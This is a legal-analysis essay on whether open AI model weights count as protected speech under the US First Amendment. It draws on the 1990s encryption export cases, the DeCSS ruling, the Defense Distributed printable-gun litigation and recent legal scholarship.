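# Are Open Model Weights Free Speech? The First Amendment and the Crypto-Wars Comparison

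## The encryption cases of the 1990s and what they decided

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Running code uses them with the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) to produce outputs. Open weights are weights that a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some defenders of open weights in the United States argue that the government may not restrict their publication. They reason that weights are code, and that code is speech, as federal courts held in the 1990s when the government tried to control the export of encryption software. On this view, restricting weights is censorship, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

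The middle step comes from three lawsuits about source code, which is a program as people write and read it, in a language such as C. Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, a long string of 0s and 1s that the machine can read. Weights don't fit either description neatly, so it matters which kind of code the judges considered.

The First Amendment can apply to something, which is called coverage, without protecting it against a particular restriction. Street marches are covered, for example, but courts often uphold rules about when and where people may march. The test for a restriction on covered expression depends mainly on the government's reason for acting. If the government objects to what the expression communicates, the restriction normally faces strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government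 interest. If the government's reason has nothing to do with the message, the restriction faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden no more speech than necessary. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop expression before publication, for example by requiring a licence.

### Encryption as a munition

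Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports under the same law as weapons exports. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) described the department's Munitions List as covering items from tanks and body armour to radar systems, with one category for cryptographic equipment and software capable of keeping information secret. Anyone who wanted to export a listed item needed a licence. The government wanted to protect its intelligence-gathering, because the more widely encryption spread, the harder it would be for the United States to read the communications of foreign targets.

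In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which wrote stricter rules for encryption than for other software. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions against access from abroad, and the usual exemption for publicly available software did not apply. The rules did not cover printed source code, although the government reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan.

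None of this stopped Americans from using strong encryption within the United States, so in April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip. It was a voluntary standard built around a chip from the National Security Agency (NSA) that would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to calls. Civil-liberties groups and much of the industry objected. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the access mechanism and keep the encryption. Few people bought the devices, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years. The fight over Clipper was political and produced no First Amendment ruling, but the export rules did end up in court.

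### Bernstein and Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper containing analysis and equations, in two short C programs, and later in English instructions that restated the programs step by step. Snuffle was partly a political argument. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any input to a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one and compiled the program.

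Bernstein asked the State Department on 30 June 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, according to his chronology in *Bernstein v. United States*. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the paper, the programs and the instructions. He sued in February 1995. Four months later, the department said that its rules did not restrict the paper after all.

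Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 1996), a digital-rights group that supported the suit, announced this as the first US decision to hold that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Patel saw "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French, and she thought it irrelevant that Snuffle was easy to compile and essentially functional. In her view object code also works as a language, because compiling translates what a program expresses without removing it. That December, in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of State et al*, Patel (1996) held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she held the same of the new Commerce Department rules,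 in a declaration that referred to encryption software generally, without distinguishing source code from object code.

The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's judgment by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) ruled on narrower grounds than Patel had. She first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the rules as a whole without waiting for officials to refuse him a licence. He could if the rules gave officials too much discretion and were closely enough tied to expression. The rules clearly met the first condition, because they let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no further guidance.

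To decide whether source code was expression, Fletcher relied on sworn statements from cryptographers and programmers, who said they used it to set out methods more precisely than English allowed. She compared this to mathematicians' use of equations and economists' use of graphs. The government offered no contrary evidence. It argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly without informing anybody, and that the rules were aimed only at this function. Fletcher answered that source code does not control a computer until someone compiles it, and that people write it to be read. More important in her view, a small amount of "direct functionality" did not remove constitutional protection from the expression mixed with it. A footnote adds that when the Supreme Court considered a protester's burning of his draft card, it did not ask whether the fire had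 kept him warm. If functionality did remove protection, Fletcher reasoned, the government could license speech once computers could obey spoken commands.

The licensing procedure failed because it lacked the short, fixed deadlines and prompt review by a judge that a licensing scheme for speech needs. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An internal appeal only had to finish within a reasonable time, and applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court.

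Fletcher limited the decision's reach. She offered "no opinion" on object code, since Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers express ideas in it. She denied that all software is expressive, writing that "much of it surely is not", and she left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply. The ruling may have looked broader than it was because Patel's declaration also covered object code. The government asked the panel to narrow the declaration, but the panel declined, saying it had no power to rewrite the regulations line by line. The judgment therefore covered object code without any finding that it was speech.

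The majority was also less solid than the vote suggests. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but accepted that the First Amendment does not protect the functional side of source code, and he suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine and exporting it as closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who obtain such code want to use it rather than read it. He allowed that an academic like Bernstein might have a good claim about his own activities, but he rejected the challenge to the rules as a whole.

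On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the three judges issued their opinion, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999) withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel of the court in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, so no court has to follow it, though lawyers can still borrow its reasoning.

### Karn's book and Karn's disk

By then another federal court had taken a very different view of a similar dispute. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains the source code of several encryption algorithms. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk that held the same source code, and the department classified it as a defense article. His appeals failed, and in its final letter the U.S.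 Department of State (1995) confirmed that the disk belonged on the Munitions List.

Karn argued in court that treating the book and the disk differently was absurd, since anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code. Richey found the distinction rational because Karn had conceded that encrypting something from the printed page took more time and effort than using the disk.

On the First Amendment claim, Richey assumed that source code is speech without deciding the question. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the government was controlling the disk to keep foreign targets from using it to hide their communications, not because of any ideas the code expressed. Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, since the same algorithms were already available overseas. Richey declined to examine that argument because he considered whether the spread of encryption harmed the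 United States a foreign-policy judgment for the President. His ruling is the most favorable to the government in the three cases, and it shows that First Amendment coverage may offer little protection when a judge defers to the government on the facts.

It did not become settled law either. The rules moved to the Commerce Department days before the appeal was due to be heard. In January 1997 the appeals court in Washington sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules, without deciding the constitutional question (Karn, 1999, *The Applied Cryptography Case*).

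### The rules loosen and the cases run out

On 14 January 2000, with the Bernstein rehearing pending, the Commerce Department relaxed its controls. The main change for programmers was that they could now make source code publicly available online without a licence, as long as they notified the government. According to a 2002 posting on the Politech mailing list, cryptographers still had to send software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners, and had to wait for approval if its source code was not public.

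The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, was the first court to rule after the change. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The trial judge ruled against him, holding that the function of source code overshadowed what it expressed.

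Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley*. He compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because programmers use source code to exchange ideas about programming, he held that the First Amendment protects it. This is protection in the sense that this account calls coverage, because Martin added that the code's function matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. He named intermediate scrutiny as the test and accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in speech. But he also wrote that the government must show its feared harms to be "real, not merely conjectural", which is close to the inquiry that Richey had refused to make. Martin did not make that inquiry himself. The rules had changed since the trial, so he sent the case back for the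 lower court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new ones.

Bernstein's case went back to Patel in April 2000 for the same reason. The *Bernstein Second Supplemental Complaint* (2002) acknowledged that the new rules had "dramatically reduced" the restraints on him but challenged those that remained. At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, conceded that the regulators did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm, and that book publishers needed no licence.

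Those assurances ended the case in 2003, although accounts differ on the date and the legal ground. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reports that the government won summary judgment on 8 July because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that he had no sufficient injury to sue over. Bernstein's own website, cr.yp.to, gives the ground as ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide. A news item from OODA Loop (2003) says Patel dismissed the suit on a Wednesday in mid-October. Bernstein issued his press release that day, so the item probably gives the date of the announcement rather than the ruling. The accounts do not conflict on the main point, which is that Patel did not decide whether the current rules were constitutional. She told Bernstein that he could return if he faced a "concrete threat of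 enforcement", according to the passage he quoted in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Bernstein got most of the freedom he had asked for through changes in the rules and promises made in court, but the final judgment went to the government.

### The precedent that remained

The Ninth Circuit's opinion, the fullest judicial case for treating source code as expression, has had no legal force since September 1999. Patel's earlier rulings do not bind other judges because they came from a trial court, and the government later replaced the regulations they concerned. Richey only assumed that the First Amendment covered Karn's disk. In Junger's appeal, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that holding is binding in the circuit's four states. Martin explained what object code is but ruled only on source code,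 and no surviving ruling in these cases holds that all code is speech. He also left undecided whether the export controls were lawful.

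## Whether weights are themselves expression

The encryption rulings concerned programs that people had written, so using them to defend open weights takes a further argument: publishing code communicates ideas, weights are like code in the ways that matter, and therefore the First Amendment covers the publication of weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) answered a version of this argument from a comment to the US government led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla. The comment cited the source-code cases and warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, now argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption.

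### What a padlock communicates

Orin Kerr, also a law professor, objected in 2000 to the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in Junger's appeal. The court had held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers exchange ideas through it, and Kerr thought this reasoning would cover everything. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr imagines someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The best way is to hand over a padlock and let the other person take it apart. A padlock therefore communicates ideas about itself very well, just as robbing a bank is an excellent lesson in how to rob one. If that kind of information counted as expression, the law could no longer separate speech from conduct.

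Much of the reasoning in the encryption rulings survives this objection, because cryptographers had sworn that they used source code to explain their methods to each other, and nobody uses padlocks that way. But Kerr's example does show that code is not speech simply because it is code. Rozenshtein would extend coverage to code only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one, though he admits that this leaves no clear dividing line. His test is stricter than those in the encryption appeals, where neither Fletcher nor Martin asked which role was larger. One federal appeals court has since sided with Kerr. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for printing guns, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) cited him when she held that courts cannot assume the First Amendment covers a piece of code.

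### Instructions or data

That leaves the premise that weights are like code. Rozenshtein compares the source code for a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows the basics of the programming language Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot interpret the weights, which are a list of numbers. People distribute weights so that computers can perform inference, or apply the model to an input. He concludes that weights are instructions to a machine and should be classed with object code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, make the same comparison and add that engineers do not discuss a model parameter by parameter. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct because people do not use them to communicate.

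Comparing weights to object code weakens the case for protecting them less than these writers suggest. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in Bernstein's case, but Fletcher expressly offered no opinion on whether it was protected. As Krause reads *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned software for unlocking encrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers object code as well as source code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another, although the court upheld the restriction. A defender of open weights could therefore accept the comparison, but would still have to show that programmers communicate with each other through weights.

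In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis rejects the comparison altogether and argues that weights are data. An AI system's algorithms use the weights to calculate an output from an input, and the weights usually stay fixed. For instance, many systems have a "temperature" setting that makes answers more or less predictable, and changing it alters the algorithm's behavior but not the weights. Paradis accepts that governments have considerable room to restrict algorithms, because courts tend to treat publishing instructions as conduct with an expressive element. But he argues that the weights of a language model encode a body of human writing, which is speech in the fullest sense. He limits this claim to language models and says that a model of protein folding or the game of Go would get only the protection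 that scientific data get.

Paradis describes the files correctly. A typical weights file contains no commands, and a separate program has to load the numbers and multiply them by numbers that represent the user's text. But the weights determine what that program can do. The same short program will run a model that writes poems or a model that writes malware, depending on which file the user loads. Rozenshtein anticipated the argument from data. He grants that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, and that the First Amendment may protect scientific data. But he answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and rarely as a description of the world.

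Krause's opinion gives that answer some support. Defense Distributed, the company that published the gun files, had called them "mere information stores" that did nothing on their own. It relied on a remark by the Supreme Court in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and spreading information is speech. Krause replied that the Court had decided that case on other grounds. She also pointed to rulings that the First Amendment does not cover navigation charts, which are full of information but serve pilots as tools, like a compass. On this reasoning, weights could be data and still fall outside the First Amendment.

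### Weights without an author

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) raises a separate objection, that weights will almost never be the expression of any human being because no human writes them. A training program typically starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Engineers design the process, but they don't choose the billions of values it produces.

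Paradis replies that people decide what the machine learns from. He writes that choosing training data takes careful judgment and is the subject of many papers and dissertations, including his own. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority wrote that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others", and Paradis notes that this holds even when a company curates with algorithms. He sees no principled reason to treat the curation of a language model differently. If the texts that go into a model are speech, and selecting them is editorial judgment, he asks at what point encoding them removes First Amendment protection. He adds that the selection gives a model a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer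 very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's, and he says the Chinese government audits training data because it wants models to express ideas it considers right.

The weak point in this reply is the word "presenting". A social media feed shows users other people's posts in the order the company chose, but someone who downloads a weights file cannot browse the texts behind it, and the developer may never have published them. *Moody* would give a developer a good claim to publish a training set as a curated collection. Extending that claim to numbers that a computer calculated from the collection needs a further argument. The majority was also offering guidance to lower courts, as Paradis acknowledges, and it was not considering AI models.

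Paradis also draws on copyright law, which protects the choices people make in selecting and arranging others' work, but copyright scholarship only partly supports him. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) describes weights as a compressed copy of the training set, or of a work derived from it, which fits his account of encoding. But it leaves open whether choosing the data and settings makes the developer an author of the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights lack the clear human authorship of object code, which at least derives from a program that somebody wrote by hand. It takes no position on the First Amendment, however, and warns that constitutional protection may require a different degree of human control than copyright does.

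A newer reply draws on how some companies shape a model's character. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written statement of values that it calls a constitution, which it uses to generate training examples and rank possible responses. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026), Doğa Özden, then a law student, argues that this makes the model an expressive work. He says that writing the constitution is plainly speech and that the weights are the finished product of a process that also requires human judgment, for example about whether the model refuses too often or has become preachy. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to make wedding websites whose message she rejected.

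This answers the authorship objection better than curation does, because it identifies both an author and the ideas that the author wanted to put into the model. But both sides in *303 Creative* had agreed that the websites were expressive, whereas people dispute whether weights are. Özden was also writing about government pressure on Anthropic to build models with different values. A rule against publishing a file because of what it enables people to do would not force the developer to say anything. His reasoning also gives little help to a developer who releases a model without training any particular values into it.

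### Weights without a reader

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also argue that no human can read weights. Leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model. The three authors think weights fail both parts of a test that the Supreme Court has used to decide when conduct counts as communication. The person must intend "to convey a particularized message", and the audience must be likely to understand it.

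Paradis answers that almost all electronic speech is unreadable in raw form. Nobody can read the marks on a CD or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable, and a digital image is a mass of numbers until software decodes it. He also denies that expression needs a definite message, since the First Amendment protects a song's music as strongly as its lyrics. Josh Blackman and Flores (2026) make a similar point for Defense Distributed in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, citing *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court declined to require that protected expression carry a narrow message that can be put into words.

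These replies show that being unreadable is not enough to put weights outside the First Amendment, but weights also differ from recordings. A CD player reproduces the performance that the musicians recorded, whereas a language model generates new text that depends on the user's request and may contain nothing the developer ever thought of. Paradis concedes that language models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does, and that they generally don't convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. He argues that these differences don't matter under existing doctrine. He may be right about images and music, which everyone accepts as an artist's expression, but applying the same reasoning to weights assumes that they are expression too, which is the question in dispute.

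The legibility argument also rests on facts that could change. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Rozenshtein doubts that people will ever read weights directly, the way characters in the film *The Matrix* read its code. But if better tools let researchers find a particular idea or method in a weights file quickly and reliably, they might exchange weights to show each other their results. They could then testify to this, as the cryptographers did about source code in Bernstein's case.

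Such progress would help an audience understand the weights but would do less to show that anyone intended a message. A researcher who discovers how a model does arithmetic learns about the model, much as Kerr's student learns about a padlock by taking it apart, but the developer may not have known the method was there. Interpretability would matter more if developers could also use it to write chosen ideas into the weights for others to find. Weights would then start to work like a language, and both the authorship and legibility objections would weaken.

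### The printable-gun case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing such files for use by the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, other than a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to produce a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects all computer code.

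On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled against them. Krause agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison between source code and a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. A rule that covered all code would also protect people who distribute computer viruses.

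Krause told courts to look at five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- the purpose for which it operates;
- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not explain how to weigh these signs, because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to apply them. Their complaint listed file types without explaining which ones the New Jersey law restricted or what ideas the files conveyed. They asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, which Krause considered too general. The plaintiffs had declined the trial judge's offer to let them add detail, so Krause upheld the dismissal. She acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, a difficulty that weights share.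 She did not decide whether the gun files were speech.

Bloomberg Law reported in *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. The result is mixed for defenders of open weights. The Third Circuit confirmed that code can qualify for protection, but a developer must produce evidence of expression before a court will examine the government's reasons for a restriction. According to Blackman and Flores, a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five-part inquiry two weeks later.

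Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to take the case. Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and courts consider its function later, when they decide whether the restriction is lawful. They compare this with threats and incitement, which courts analyze as speech despite their practical effects. They also complain that the new test forces plaintiffs to supply an expert-level technical account before they can gather any evidence.

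New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket. The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case. If it does, it might still avoid the question about code, because the petition also raises the question of whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas rather than New Jersey. Even if Defense Distributed won on the code question, a developer would still have to show that weights communicate something, because the petition concerns "communicative computer code".

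### A script, a weights file and a protest

Three hypothetical releases show how the Third Circuit's signs might apply to AI. The first is a short Python training script that a researcher posts so others can study and reuse the method. The second is a file of 7 billion weights with no explanation. The third is the same file, but the developer releases it with a paper condemning a government restriction on open weights and calls the release an act of protest.

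| Sign | Training script | Bare weights file | Weights released in protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code | Numbers for a program to load | The same numbers, with a paper in English |
| Use | People read, edit and run it | People run or modify the model | People read the paper and may run the model |
| Who communicates with whom | A researcher with other programmers, and with a computer | Mainly a user with a machine | The developer with the public and the government |
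| Purpose | To explain a method and train a model | To make the model work | To oppose the restriction and make the model available |
| What it communicates | The steps of the method | Nothing a person can read directly | Opposition to the restriction |

The training script has a strong claim to coverage. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about training algorithms generally, because engineers write, discuss and refine them in readable text. The script also makes a computer do something, but so did Bernstein's programs.

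The bare weights file has a much weaker claim. At 5,000 numbers a page it would fill 1.4 million pages, while the source code in Bernstein's case took up fewer than four. The blogger Alec Muffett, who dismissed Rozenshtein's article as "poppycock", predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. A toy model might fit on a T-shirt, but this one would not. An encyclopedia is long too, so length alone doesn't disqualify the file. But a person could read every page without learning what the model does, which weakens the claim. The developer could strengthen it by presenting evidence of how researchers study the weights, or of the values that the company deliberately trained into them. Because the test depends on such facts, it could come out differently for two files of the same size and format.

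Rozenshtein suggests that the First Amendment might also cover weights because of the rights of people who use a model. The government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not itself speech, and restricting weights might similarly interfere with users' rights. He doubts that this argument would help much in practice, since most people use models through online services and never need the weights.

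The protest has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection of any release involving weights. The First Amendment covers the paper regardless of what accompanies it, and Rozenshtein accepts that the amendment would also apply where distributing weights expresses opposition to AI regulation. But the message comes from the act of release and would be the same if the file contained a different model. Someone who later copied the file to another website without comment could not rely on the original developer's protest. Krause also repeats the Supreme Court's warning that conduct is not speech merely because a person intends it to express an idea. Rozenshtein argues that even if a court accepted the protest as expression, the government could restrict the release if the restriction satisfied intermediate scrutiny.

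## What the government could restrict if weights were covered

If a court held that the First Amendment covers weights, the government would have to justify restricting them, and might well succeed. Richey assumed that Karn's disk was speech and still ruled for the State Department. How much the government would have to prove would depend on how the court classified weights.

| Classification of weights | Usual test | What the government must show |
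|---|---|---|
| Pure speech, like a book | Strict scrutiny, if the law targets content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction |
| Code that both expresses and functions | Intermediate scrutiny, if the law targets the function | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
| A tool for speaking or receiving information | Usually intermediate scrutiny | The same |
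| Not covered | Rational-basis review | A legitimate purpose and a reasonable way of pursuing it |

Rozenshtein would put most releases of weights in the last row, but he agrees with Salib and Bloomfield that even there, courts would rightly strike down a law that forbade AI systems from criticizing the government.

### Strict scrutiny is not always fatal

Paradis, who wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to rules on language models, accepts that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny, but Mark and Scher think it could win a case about dangerous models. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for foreign terrorist groups. The ban applied even to teaching two listed groups about law and peaceful conflict resolution, and the government did not have to prove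 that either group was planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher infer that the government can have a compelling interest in preventing harms that have not happened yet. They expect judges to find the spread of biological weapons more persuasive than loss of control over AI, which may seem too abstract.

*Holder* is an imperfect comparison because the law there applied to support that people gave to a listed group or coordinated with it, and the Court stressed that they could still speak independently. A developer who publishes weights for everyone looks more like an independent speaker than like someone training a terrorist group.

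### The DVD case

Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. A program called DeCSS removed the encryption, and Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted it on the magazine's website. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing tools for getting around such encryption. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it.

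Judge Jon Newman upheld the order for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). He agreed with Corley that code is speech when it conveys information to a human reader, however few people can read it, just as a novel written in 0s and 1s would still be a novel. But he rejected Corley's comparison of code to blueprints and recipes, because those achieve nothing until a person understands them and acts, while code can take effect after a single click. He therefore treated DeCSS as part speech and part function, and found that the law targeted only its ability to make a computer decrypt a DVD. He compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

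Newman therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. The government could have punished only the people who copied films illegally, but this test does not require the least restrictive method. He also counted it against the challengers that they had not suggested any way to prevent instant worldwide distribution that would restrict less speech.

Part of this reasoning fits weights well. Newman quoted Kaplan's view that somebody will inevitably use such a program once it is released, and that every recipient can pass on perfect copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

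However, DeCSS did one thing, while a language model does thousands, nearly all of them lawful, so withholding a whole model to prevent a few dangerous uses would burden far more speech. A language model's function is also harder to separate from content, because much of what it does is produce text. If the government fears that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, its concern is what somebody will read. Mark and Scher accept that a court might treat safety tests of a model's text as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Newman's approach would work better for a model that can break into computers by itself, since that harm doesn't depend on anyone reading the output.

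### A right to use a model

The argument that weights are a tool focuses on users rather than developers. Someone who drafts a petition with a language model is speaking, and someone who asks it about a disease is seeking information. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein describe general AI systems as tools for composing, transmitting or refining human expression, which get weaker protection than expression itself. They expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny in many such cases. A law that singled out a tool because people speak with it could face a stricter test. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

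The strength of this argument depends partly on whether a model's outputs are speech. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that they are not. He and his co-authors point out that developers build these systems to generate almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know little about. Salib and his co-authors conclude that the description is not a communication from one human to another.

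*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that this search for a human speaker is unnecessary. The Supreme Court has repeatedly protected the right to receive information, and Barthold thinks the effect on the reader is what matters, whatever the source. Like Paradis, Barthold also relies on developers' editorial choices. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) adds that the Court has protected video games even though players help determine what happens on screen.

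The many right-to-receive cases Barthold lists concern pamphlets, books, films and other things that people made. They show that listeners have rights even when the government dislikes the speaker, but they don't decide whether a listener has the same right when there is no speaker. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They write that hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech, but they expect courts to treat text that a person creates with a model as that person's own protected expression.

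The first court to face the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but that she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. Barthold reads the order as a conclusion that outputs might not be protected. *The Listener's First Amendment* ties her refusal to the early stage of the case, which seems the better reading because Conway put the words "at this stage" in the heading of that part of the order, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI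 Can Proceed*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the issue has since come up in a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

Even if people have a right to use a model, the government could use Newman's reasoning to argue that online access is enough. Corley's side had complained that without DeCSS a student could not copy clips from a DVD into a documentary. Newman replied that the student could point a camera at the screen, and that fair use does not guarantee anyone their "preferred technique". By the same reasoning, a right to use a model might not include a right to download it if it is already available online.

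But the films belonged to the studios, whereas the developer of an open model wants to give away its own work. Hosted access can also be a poor substitute. The host can record what users ask, refuse requests, change the model or withdraw it, and researchers usually cannot inspect the weights. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on most signs at homes because residents had no adequate substitute. A researcher who needed the weights could make a similar argument. The argument would be much weaker for someone who only wanted to chat with the model, unless nobody hosted it.

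### Licences, penalties and lawsuits

Only some restrictions on open weights are prior restraints, although defenders of open weights sometimes use the term for all of them. A law that requires a developer to get a licence before publishing is a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers the weights. A law that fines the developer after the release of a dangerous model is not, although the threat of a fine may also discourage publication. Nor is a law that doesn't restrict publication but makes people liable for the harm they do with a model. The timing matters because a licensing office can block publication before any court has found it unlawful.

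Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. Mark and Scher say the government must show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", but those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence. In its short opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden, so the exact standard is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest.

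In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal trial judge in Wisconsin granted the government's request to block a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The end of the case also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once other people have the same material. Mark and Scher note that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in 2025 they saw no comparable evidence about AI.

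A developer could not expect to win just by citing the Pentagon Papers case. Kaplan's order also barred Corley from publishing DeCSS, but Newman reviewed the order under intermediate scrutiny because it targeted what the program did. The developer would first have to persuade a court that the government objected to what the weights communicate.

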